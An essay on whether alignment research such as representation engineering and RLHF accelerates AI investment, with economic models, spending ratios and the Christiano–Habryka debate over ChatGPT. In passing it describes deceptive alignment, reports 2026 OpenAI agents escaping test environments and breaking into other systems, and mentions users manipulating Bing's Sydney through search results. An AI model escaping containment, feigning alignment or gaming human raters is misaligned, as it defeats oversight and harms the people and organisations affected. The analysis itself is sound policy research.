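Apparent safety can make people less cautious, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named as a risk of their own research in *Representation Engineering*. They looked for patterns in a model's internal activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. To find one, they gave the model pairs of inputs, for example with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and calculated the direction along which its activations differed most. They could influence whether the model lied by shifting its activations along this direction. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points.

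In an appendix to the paper, Zou and colleagues answer a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika devised for assessing research of this kind. Asked how the work might hasten general capabilities or catastrophic risks, they replied that people might worry less about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to be well-behaved until it is powerful enough to pursue its own goals. This might encourage developers or countries to race harder. They also argued that the method does not broadly improve capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed, so the risk they named does not depend on the method making models more capable.

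They gave no evidence that this would happen, but events in 2026 make it more plausible. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Engadget reported. If unsolved alignment is a developer's reason to slow down, research that appears to solve it removes that reason. Alignment research is meant to do this when the solution is real. The danger comes from methods that reassure people more than they reduce the risk.

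It is less clear that developers need truthfulness research to feel reassured. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed it after cutting off their internet access, which limits what a dishonest model can do but does not make it honest. Truthfulness research can also make developers more cautious, because a good test for deception sometimes finds it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests.

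### Complements and substitutes

Suppose at least one of these channels works, so that truthfulness increases what a developer can earn. Let *K* be the amount of computing power the developer buys, *c* the price of each unit, *t* the truthfulness of its models and *R*(*K*, *t*) its revenue. Its profit is *R*(*K*, *t*) − *cK*. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so *R*_K is the revenue from one more unit of computing power. Assume each further unit adds less revenue than the one before, so *R*_KK is negative.

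The developer buys computing power until the last unit only just pays for itself. At that amount, *K*\*,

*R*_K(*K*\*, *t*) = *c*.

If truthfulness rises slightly and the price stays the same, *K*\* has to change so that the equation still holds:

*R*_KK × d*K*\*/d*t* + *R*_Kt = 0, so d*K*\*/d*t* = −*R*_Kt / *R*_KK.

Since *R*_KK is negative, *K*\* rises only if *R*_Kt is positive, meaning that truthfulness increases the revenue from an extra unit of computing power. Economists would then call truthfulness and computing power complements. If *R*_Kt is negative, they are substitutes, and the developer buys less computing power as its models become more truthful. If truthfulness adds the same revenue whatever the size of the model, *K*\* stays the same and the developer makes more profit.

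For an example of complements, let *R* = *A*(*t*) × √*K*, where *A* rises with truthfulness. Then *K*\* = (*A*/2*c*)². With *A* = 20 and *c* = $1, the developer buys 100 units and takes in $200. If greater truthfulness raises *A* by 10%, to 22, the developer buys 121 units, a 21% increase in scaling, and takes in $242. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the returns to computing power diminish. The same rise in *A* increases *K*\* by about 13% if *K*^0.2 replaces √*K*, and by 61% if *K*^0.8 does.

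A buyer who needs a fixed level of quality, and will pay nothing for more, needs less computing power when models are more truthful. Suppose quality is *t* × √*K*, where *t* is truthfulness and *K* is computing power, and the buyer requires a quality of 20. This takes 100 units of computing power at *t* = 2 and about 83 at *t* = 2.2, so a 10% improvement in truthfulness cuts computing by 17%. Cotra observed that there is often a right size of model for a commercial job, such as recognising objects for a self-driving car. Better fine-tuning lets a smaller model do such a job. Total computing would still rise if the lower cost increased the number of jobs by more than 21%.

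Many buyers fall between these extremes, paying more for higher quality but less for each further improvement. If every doubling of quality adds the same number of dollars to what they will pay, the two effects cancel and *K*\* does not change. Truthfulness and computing power are complements if each successive doubling adds more dollars than the last, and substitutes if each adds fewer.

### How abstention changes the return to scaling

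How a model becomes more truthful also matters. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the smaller model got 70 right and the larger one 85, and a right answer was worth $1. Suppose training could teach either model to decline exactly the questions it would get wrong. The table shows how much more a customer would be willing to pay for the larger model than for the smaller one, with and without this training. A model that would lose the customer money is worth $0, because nobody has to buy it.

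| Cost of a wrong answer | Smaller model, guessing | Larger model, guessing | Gain from scaling if both guess | Gain from scaling if both decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $40 | $70 | $30 | $15 |
| $3 | $0 | $40 | $40 | $15 |
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $15 |

When errors cost little, teaching the models to decline questions reduces the gain from scaling, because part of the larger model's appeal was that it made fewer errors. When an error costs $10, neither model is worth buying until it can decline questions, and only then is the larger one worth more than the smaller one. Teaching the models to decline starts to increase the gain from scaling at about $4.67 per error. In this example, research on abstention would raise spending on scaling where it led customers to buy models they had avoided because of errors, and would lower spending where customers already put up with errors.

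Scaling could also either raise or lower safety training in Tsoy's model. Total safety training tends to rise when the costs that training cannot remove fall, because firms with lower costs sell more and have more to lose from accidents. If scaling makes a model more useful and so lowers those costs, it complements safety training. But safety training also rises with *b*, the costs that training can remove. If a larger model made fewer of the errors behind these costs even without safety training, *b* would fall and developers would have less reason to train for safety.

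### Today's market and its limits

Both kinds of buyer exist today. If GPT-6.1 Sol can do a customer's work as well as Astra can, the customer will pay about 80% less for the same number of tokens by using Sol, and has no use for a larger model. OpenAI markets Astra for complex professional projects, in which one mistake can spoil many hours of work. In the earlier ten-step example, a moderately higher success rate at each step made a model several times as likely to finish the task. When a model's value rises this steeply with its reliability, truthfulness and computing power are likely to be complements. The developers that spend most on scaling compete for this kind of work, so for the spending that worried Cotra's critics, the two are more likely to be complements than substitutes. This is an inference from the products on sale, and measuring *R*_Kt could overturn it.

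Scaling is also limited by the supply of computing power, which may hardly respond to higher demand at first because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Suppose that supply is fixed at 100 units in the square-root example and that *A* rises by 10% across the industry. Developers bid the price up by 10% and spend 10% more on the same 100 units. The extra money goes to the suppliers of chips and electricity, who then have a reason to expand, so the additional scaling comes later.

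If a developer would like to buy *K*\* but cannot raise the money, any additional profit lets it buy more computing power, even if truthfulness does not raise the return on that computing power. OpenAI was still raising a funding round in November 2026 after postponing its stock market listing until 2027, which suggests that leading developers depend on outside investors. For such companies, the adoption and demonstration channels can matter even if *R*_Kt is zero. But if investors are already willing to pay for every chip on the market, extra revenue will do little to speed up scaling until suppliers can deliver more.

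## How much investment the research would have to cause

Truthfulness research could draw money into scaling without drawing enough to matter. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra estimated that each dollar of alignment work would have to cause about $100 of other investment for the effect to matter. She based that figure on her estimate that AI as a whole received tens of billions of dollars a year in 2021, about a hundred times as much as the kind of alignment work she was proposing.

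### Where the $100 comes from

Let *T* be yearly spending on AI, *a* yearly spending on alignment, *x* the cost of a project and *I*, as before, its investment effect. The project raises alignment spending by the fraction *x*/*a* and AI spending by the fraction *I*/*T*. These are equal when

*I* = *x* × *T*/*a*.

Suppose AI spending (*T*) is $50 billion and alignment spending (*a*) is $500 million. A $10 million project then adds 2% to alignment spending, and it would have to draw in $1 billion to add 2% to AI spending.

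The ratio depends heavily on what counts as alignment. Cotra guessed that projects using human demonstrations and feedback, including commercial ones, received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that other alignment research received tens of millions. AI spending is roughly 100 times the larger figure and roughly 1,000 times the smaller one.

Cotra's $100 is the amount of AI investment that each dollar of alignment research would have to cause to increase AI spending by the same percentage as alignment work. The research does net harm when *I* × *h* > *B*, so $100 is the threshold for net harm only if 1% more alignment work does exactly as much good as 1% more AI spending does harm. The threshold falls to $20 if the alignment work does a fifth as much good, and rises to $500 if it does five times as much. The calculation also values alignment work by its cost, so a dollar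 spent on an important discovery counts the same as a dollar spent on a project from which nobody learns anything.

### Is such leverage rare?

Cotra thought it possible but unlikely that each dollar spent on the research would cause $100 of investment. Investors were already excited, AI companies were already working hard to excite them further, and she expected the boom to last several more years. She added that alignment researchers would not be trying to get a hundredfold return on their spending, which is hard even for people who are.

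The forum curator who promoted Cotra's post was not persuaded. The curator thought the alignment and existential risk communities had achieved 100-to-1 effects in the past through their actions and choice of research, but named no examples. In the same comment, the curator called the proposal one of the less frightening ones in the field, so the doubt was about this argument more than about the proposed work.

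Research findings can lead to large investments. OpenAI's chief scientist has written that around 2017 the company saw consistent returns to scaling across several research projects, and so sought much more computing power than it had planned. But those findings were about scaling itself. A paper on calibration gives a company much less reason to expect that a larger model will be worth its price.

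Companies founded on safety have also attracted a great deal of capital:

- Anthropic has positioned itself as a safety-first company, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the money it had raised at $141 billion, of which it still held $131 billion. Its agreements for computing power, chips and data centres could be worth up to $807 billion over the next decade, although some are conditional.
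- Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reported that it raised $1 billion within four months and has received $8 billion in total.

Neither case measures the effect of safety research. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which would interest investors whatever the company's views on safety. Safe Superintelligence's founder, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and investors may have been attracted by his record or the prospect of superintelligence. Some of the money would have gone to rival developers if these companies had not existed. The cases do show that companies concerned with safety can still raise large sums.

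Even if high leverage is rare, it can dominate the average. Suppose 200 alignment projects cost $5 million each, or $1 billion together. If one draws in $150 billion and the other 199 draw in nothing, the average is $150 of investment per dollar of research, which is above Cotra's figure. Someone who examined 20 of the projects at random would have a 90% chance of missing that one and concluding that such research doesn't affect investment. A funder choosing between projects in advance needs the expected effect, including small chances of very large effects. Researchers still dispute whether human feedback had an effect of this kind through ChatGPT.

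### Displacement and messaging

Cotra's point about displacing profit-seekers means the net effect on investment is smaller than the gross effect. If businesses would have produced half of the demonstrations at the same time anyway, only half of the resulting investment counts toward the research's effect.

This is in tension with another part of her post, where she argued that the work was neglected and suspected that businesses were running very few projects like hers, if any. The more neglected the work is, the less it displaces other people's work. Both claims can be true if a project has separable parts. A company might soon have built an impressive medical assistant anyway, but would have had little reason to work out how people without medical training could supervise it. The assistant would then account for most of the investment effect, and the work on supervision for most of the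 safety benefit.

Cotra also hoped that alignment work would divert some money from larger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, giving safety research more computing power delays new capabilities if that power comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. An alignment project inside a company that is short of chips could therefore slow scaling a little, which would offset some of the effect of the money it attracts. The model takes the supply of computing power as given, so it cannot show which effect is larger. Gan also found that a developer loses little by committing to a safety budget before knowing how well safety research will work, but this result does not hold if safety research advances capabilities.

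Cotra's last reason was that researchers could shape their messaging to create less hype. But a company that sells the resulting model will write its own announcements, and an investor can try the product without reading any. Cotra conceded that the case for caution was stronger for exciting demonstrations than for public discussion of how soon advanced AI will arrive and how quickly it will then improve, because demonstrations attract more investment than written arguments do.

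A commenter on the post predicted that the least useful alignment projects would produce the most impressive demonstrations. If human approval is the only test of success, training favours outputs that look good to people, including investors, whether or not the outputs are correct. Cotra disagreed, because she expected machine learning researchers to be more impressed by a project that overcame the limits of its human judges. If the commenter is right, *I* tends to be largest where *B* is smallest, and an average over all alignment work makes those projects look safer than they are.

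### Money closer to dangerous systems

Justin Shovelain is credited with the argument that tens of billions of dollars is the wrong comparison, because little of that money went to work close to highly general AI. Cotra's own description of the industry gives this some support, since she wrote that most commercial spending went either to specialised applications, such as self-driving cars, or to scaling large general models. A better object detector for cars probably does little to bring general AI closer. If only a tenth of the spending went to work close to general AI, and all the new investment went to such work, $10 of new investment per dollar of alignment work would be enough for a proportional effect.

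In a reply, one commenter doubted that people in the alignment community are better than industry at improving capabilities. If they were, the commenter argued, companies would be making a mistake by not doing the same work, whatever their goals. The commenter accepted that this might sometimes happen, but expected work designed to help with alignment to be worse on average at advancing capabilities.

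This reply is reasonable about what the research contributes directly, but Shovelain's argument also applies to the money that the research attracts. Suppose an average dollar of AI spending advances general AI by 1 unit, a dollar at a leading developer by 10 units, and a dollar of alignment work by 5 units. Alignment work then advances capabilities half as much per dollar as leading developers do, which is consistent with the reply. A proportional effect requires 100 units, of which the alignment work supplies 5 directly. The other 95 could come from $95 of average spending or from $9.50 at leading developers. The direct contribution barely changes how much new investment is needed, but the destination of that investment changes it tenfold. Investors impressed by a truthful language model seem more likely to fund language models than self-driving cars.

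### Bringing a result forward

If the research is replaceable, and others would have reached the same result *d* months later, it brings forward only the spending that depends on that result, by at most *d* months. The extra spending up to any date is therefore at most *d* times the highest monthly amount of that spending.

Cotra supplied a possible value of *d*. Paul Christiano, who was motivated by long-term risks from AI, led the OpenAI team behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper in which a model learned from human ratings to summarise Reddit posts. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that without Christiano, nobody would have produced a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

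The table uses invented figures for the spending that depends on a result of this kind: $1 billion in the first year after the result appears, $2 billion in the second and $4 billion in every later year.

| Year | Spending if the result appears in 2020 | Spending if it appears in 2021 | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
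| 2023 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $0 |
| Total | $11 billion | $7 billion | $4 billion |

By the end of 2024, companies have spent $11 billion that depends on the result, but only $4 billion of it is due to the earlier date. If AI as a whole receives $50 billion a year, $4 billion is about one month's spending. A result that arrives a year early would therefore bring AI as a whole forward by a year only if almost everything else had to wait for it.

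Four billion dollars can still be a lot compared with the cost of the research. If the project cost $5 million, its leverage would be $800 per dollar, well above Cotra's $100. The leverage would fall to $100 only if the result came about six weeks early. This comparison favors the research, because its safety benefits also arrive only *d* months sooner.

The shift could be smaller than the table suggests, because computers get cheaper and a technique that appears later may spread faster if companies already have larger models to use it on. The shift could have more lasting effects if the early result determines which company leads the industry, since a rival's later discovery would not recreate that situation.

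### The ratio in 2026

Spending on AI has grown greatly since 2021. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports forecasts of 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion by July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. Fitzgerald expected about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down. Some of this money isn't for AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business.

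Alignment spending is harder to count. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists estimates for the main funders that add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is expected to provide more than half of the 2026 total. These totals cover AI safety in general, including policy, and count some money twice, but they leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment research.

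The table divides three measures of AI spending in 2026 by that $1.8 billion. The McKinsey estimate, reported in The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026*, assumes investment continued at the pace of the first half of the year. The Anthropic figure is twice a minimum estimate for the first half in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

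| AI spending in 2026 | Amount | Ratio to safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | $720–740 billion | about 400 |
| Investment in AI infrastructure and models (McKinsey) | $769 billion | about 430 |
| Computing for training, research and internal use at Anthropic alone | about $12 billion | about 7 |

The ratio of 400 is only roughly comparable to Cotra's 100, because she compared AI spending with a particular kind of alignment work. The ratio falls to 200 if AI companies spend as much on alignment as all the grantmakers together. It rises to 800 if company spending is left out and half of the grants go to something other than alignment research. Shovelain's objection also still applies. Several developers of Anthropic's size would together spend tens of times, rather than hundreds of times, as much on research and training as the grantmakers give.

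Cotra was right that the boom would last, and that AI spending would at first grow faster than alignment spending. From 2025 to 2026, safety grants roughly tripled on the bulletin's figures, while McKinsey's total rose more than fivefold. But alignment research may still have helped cause the boom. Investors' expectations are also less secure than the totals suggest. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had fallen by 70% in a year, and it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Such companies depend more on outside finance, so an encouraging result might release more money than when they had cash to spare. Supply also limits investment. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

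A larger ratio makes each project a smaller share of the total, so the project has to draw in more investment to have a proportional effect. At 400 to 1, a $10 million alignment project has to draw in about $4 billion, compared with $1 billion at 100 to 1. This makes such an effect even less likely for a typical paper.

A single breakthrough can still matter, because the amount of money it can move has grown too. A project has a more than proportional effect when it raises AI spending by a larger percentage than it raises alignment spending (*I*/*T* is greater than *x*/*a*). Suppose a $10 million project leads to a technique that raises AI spending by 1%. In the earlier example, with *T* at $50 billion and *a* at $500 million, that increase is $500 million, or $50 per dollar spent on the project, which is half of what a proportional effect requires. With *T* at $730 billion and *a* at $1.8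 billion, the increase is $7.3 billion, or $730 per dollar, which is more than the roughly $406 required. The project now exceeds the threshold even though the threshold has quadrupled, because $10 million has fallen from 2% of alignment spending to 0.6%. Few papers could plausibly raise the whole industry's spending by 1%, but a technique that every leading developer adopts might.

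## The case of human feedback and ChatGPT

RLHF is the usual candidate for a breakthrough of this kind. Researchers who worried about the long-term risks of AI developed the method for language models, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Microsoft and Google hurried to put chatbots into their products. In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both took the long-term risks seriously, argued about how much of the subsequent investment the RLHF research had caused. Christiano had led much of that research at OpenAI, and Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk.

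### From video clips to summaries

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can, which works well in games that have a score. For many other tasks, nobody can write down a suitable score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A simple reward formula may produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote the formula wanted. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this difficulty to concerns that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

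They had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a system playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would explain the choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

*P* = e^(*R*₁) / (e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)).

When the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and when *R*₁ is larger by 2, it is 88%. The system learned by trial and error to earn more of the predicted reward, while people kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

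Other researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings for years, and Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from papers published in 2012 and 2014. They reduced the amount of human feedback it required enough to make it practical for large neural networks and harder tasks.

Christiano later explained his motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He believed the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble because people cannot always judge an action's consequences, and he wanted to work on versions in which AI helps them judge. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems.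 He worked on RLHF to remove that obstacle and encourage others to work on fixing those problems.

Applying the method to language took longer than he had planned. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018 and finished a first project on language models in 2019. He saw RLHF as a step towards debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team produced the 2020 paper on summarising Reddit posts. According to *How was ChatGPT Trained?*, a set of notes on these papers, the researchers were first concerned that the usual fine-tuning might not produce the summaries people prefer. Christiano thought the result looked ready for use in products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that work. When Christiano left OpenAI at the start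 of 2021, Jan Leike took over his team.

### InstructGPT

Lowe and Leike led the project that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using the three steps of demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning. Christiano and Hilton were among their co-authors. The reward model used the 2017 formula, with whole responses in place of video clips. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to make its models more helpful and truthful while reducing their harms and biases.

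Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The contractors compared the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters, and preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They still preferred it in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. A separate group who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

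The effect on truthfulness was less uniform. In tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but also called the improvement small. Both can be true because GPT-3's rate was so low. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Contractors preferred its outputs to those of the full-sized GPT-3, so they must have liked it for other reasons.

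Training also introduced new faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to do the same.

Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Cotra had hoped alignment research might encourage this shift from scaling to fine-tuning.

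### ChatGPT and the response to it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI said it had used the same training methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. The credits list John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, first, and also include Leike, Lowe and Hilton.

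OpenAI said RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs. But the first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. It gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer. Human demonstrations could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, which differs from what the people writing the examples know.

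The response to ChatGPT was fast. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), published on 25 January 2023, described technology giants and business leaders as losing sleep over the new systems. ChatGPT reached 100 million users that month, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Microsoft had made a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and was building the technology into Office and its search engine, Bing. The same article reported that Google was speeding up the release of its own chatbot, LaMDA.

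The dates make it hard to doubt that ChatGPT affected what the big companies did, but they don't show how much of the money would have been invested without it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud computers before ChatGPT existed, so the two companies were already partners, and Microsoft might have invested more even if ChatGPT had never been released. The case is also weaker evidence about truthfulness than about alignment research in general. ChatGPT attracted users even though OpenAI warned them that it made things up. If RLHF helped attract them, it probably did so in large part by making ChatGPT follow instructions and hold a conversation.

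### Ten billion dollars

In January 2023, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue. He thought that imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy good examples, worked nearly as well, and that other quick fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more with time, but he also expected it to become more certain that others would develop it.

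In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success, since he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of it to RLHF. The estimate covered the whole industry, including what Google would now spend internally, and is separate from Microsoft's $10 billion deal.

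Christiano called the estimate unreasonable, and Habryka set out his working:

1. Investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, on a broad definition that includes spending inside companies such as Google.
2. The total could easily differ by 50% from one year to another, which is $100–250 billion.
3. About half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
4. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of this to be responsible for $10 billion, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

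He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or $5 billion, to RLHF. Another commenter thought his totals were inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would bring the total to $150 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for about 27% of the variation due to products.

Christiano's main objection was that this way of assigning credit adds up to far too much. GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the invention of better network designs also had large effects, and together these factors could not explain more than all the variation in investment. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because independent effects combine through their variances, which are the squares of their sizes. If 100 independent factors each move investment up or down by $10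 billion, the total variance is 100 × 10² = 10,000, and its square root, the typical variation, is $100 billion. Each factor explains only 1% of the variance, so many factors can each have a $10 billion effect.

Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much harm that money did, how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, and what would have happened without the research.

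### Weeks and days

Christiano preferred to measure the harm by how much sooner AGI would arrive. He guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and that a one-year rise would bring it forward by less than a week. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI money, because more of it would go directly towards AGI, but he said he was very uncertain about this multiplier. In the inequality for net harm, the multiplier raises *h*, the harm per dollar, and leaves *I* unchanged. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the multiplier accounts for much of the gap between their estimates. Habryka also allowed for a small chance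 that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

Besides speed, he worried about regulation, which he expected to become harder with Microsoft and Google both committed to AI. He also thought the two companies were less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. A commenter replied that large companies often favour rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden, disruptive products can make the public more willing to regulate. ChatGPT's effect on policy could therefore have offset some of the harm from extra investment, or added to it.

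Christiano gave a much smaller figure for his own research in a footnote he added long afterwards. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought even this small effect would place him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top 10.

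The figure of a few days covers several years of one researcher's work, while the figure of one to four weeks covers OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Christiano thought someone could reasonably call that decision very destructive. One can agree with him and still think the research did little harm, if OpenAI could have released a similar product without it.

### How much RLHF contributed

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised learning, training it only on examples of good dialogue. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it easy for them to try. People had also failed to notice how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 had been. Another commenter, apparently Cotra, likewise thought most of the excitement came from a convenient, free chat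 interface.

The best-controlled evidence about training comes from the InstructGPT project. Ouyang and colleagues compared the finished 175-billion-parameter model with a version that had only learned from demonstrations, and contractors preferred the finished one 73% of the time. Both versions started from the same base model, so this is good evidence that the later steps improved the output. However, the finished model had also learned from the contractors' rankings. A company that gave up RLHF could have spent the money on more demonstrations, which this comparison didn't test. The contractors were also judging single outputs, which is different from deciding whether to pay for a product or invest in its maker.

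Christiano relied on a different pair of models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI offered to developers. A commenter on his post, citing OpenAI's documentation, said the company had trained the first to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from the first to the second. One person who used the models most days had noticed a leap in quality between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one after that. Another had found text-davinci-002 poor at dialogue and ChatGPT obviously better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the training data or other methods between versions, so even a careful comparison would not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

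Another problem with using text-davinci-002 as the baseline is that it was also a product of research on human feedback, though not of RLHF in the strict sense, because it imitated examples that human reviewers had rated. If it was nearly as good as its successor, the reinforcement learning step added little, but human feedback as a whole may still have added more. Some people in the discussion used "RLHF" for both. A funder who wants to know how the whole line of research affected investment would need to compare ChatGPT with a model that learned nothing from human ratings.

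The timing of the releases adds to the problem. The table arranges them by how OpenAI trained each model and how people could use it.

| | Access for developers | Free public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | text-davinci-002, by about March 2022 | No clear case |
| RLHF | text-davinci-003, days before ChatGPT | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 |

For most of 2022, developers could use a capable model that followed instructions, but this caused nothing like the ChatGPT boom. OpenAI then released its RLHF model, text-davinci-003, and the free chatbot within days of each other. If it had released the model six months earlier, the reception would have shown whether RLHF could cause such excitement without the chatbot interface. The most useful comparison we lack is a free chatbot built on the same base model without RLHF.

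When Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to users in early 2023, some of them provoked it into behaving aggressively under the name Sydney. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney was an example of what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and he considered the result economically unviable.

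If the guess was right, Sydney would be evidence about worst cases, which the comparisons of the davinci models barely measure. A commenter suggested that RLHF might make little difference to a model's good answers but greatly reduce how often it gives terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a product largely based on the terrible ones. This effect would not show up in a 73% preference rate on ordinary prompts. Habryka also argued that RLHF gave developers finer control over what a chatbot would say about controversial subjects, and that such statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem had been their weaker underlying models.

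But the participants in the discussion did not know how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and one thought the company had done it badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of LaMDA did not, even though their developers had used no RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users had tried to influence it by getting pages into its search results. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to solve the problem with supervised training alone, the chatbot's failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's. That was a reasonable test, but Sydney's behaviour by itself cannot show whether its failures came from a lack of RLHF, poor data, differences in the product or hostile users.

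### Whether others would have done it

Habryka gave two reasons for thinking that RLHF was not inevitable. First, he said that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a gap of more than two years (he wrote a year and a half). He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Second, he recalled that before ChatGPT, people who worked on RLHF had justified it partly by saying that nobody else was likely to do it. If they were right, the work was less replaceable than Christiano later claimed.

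Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually, and that his work was valuable because it did so sooner and in a cleaner form. He thought Schulman's team would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing a barrier to selling AI. Christiano doubted it because he thought Schulman wanted to build useful things.

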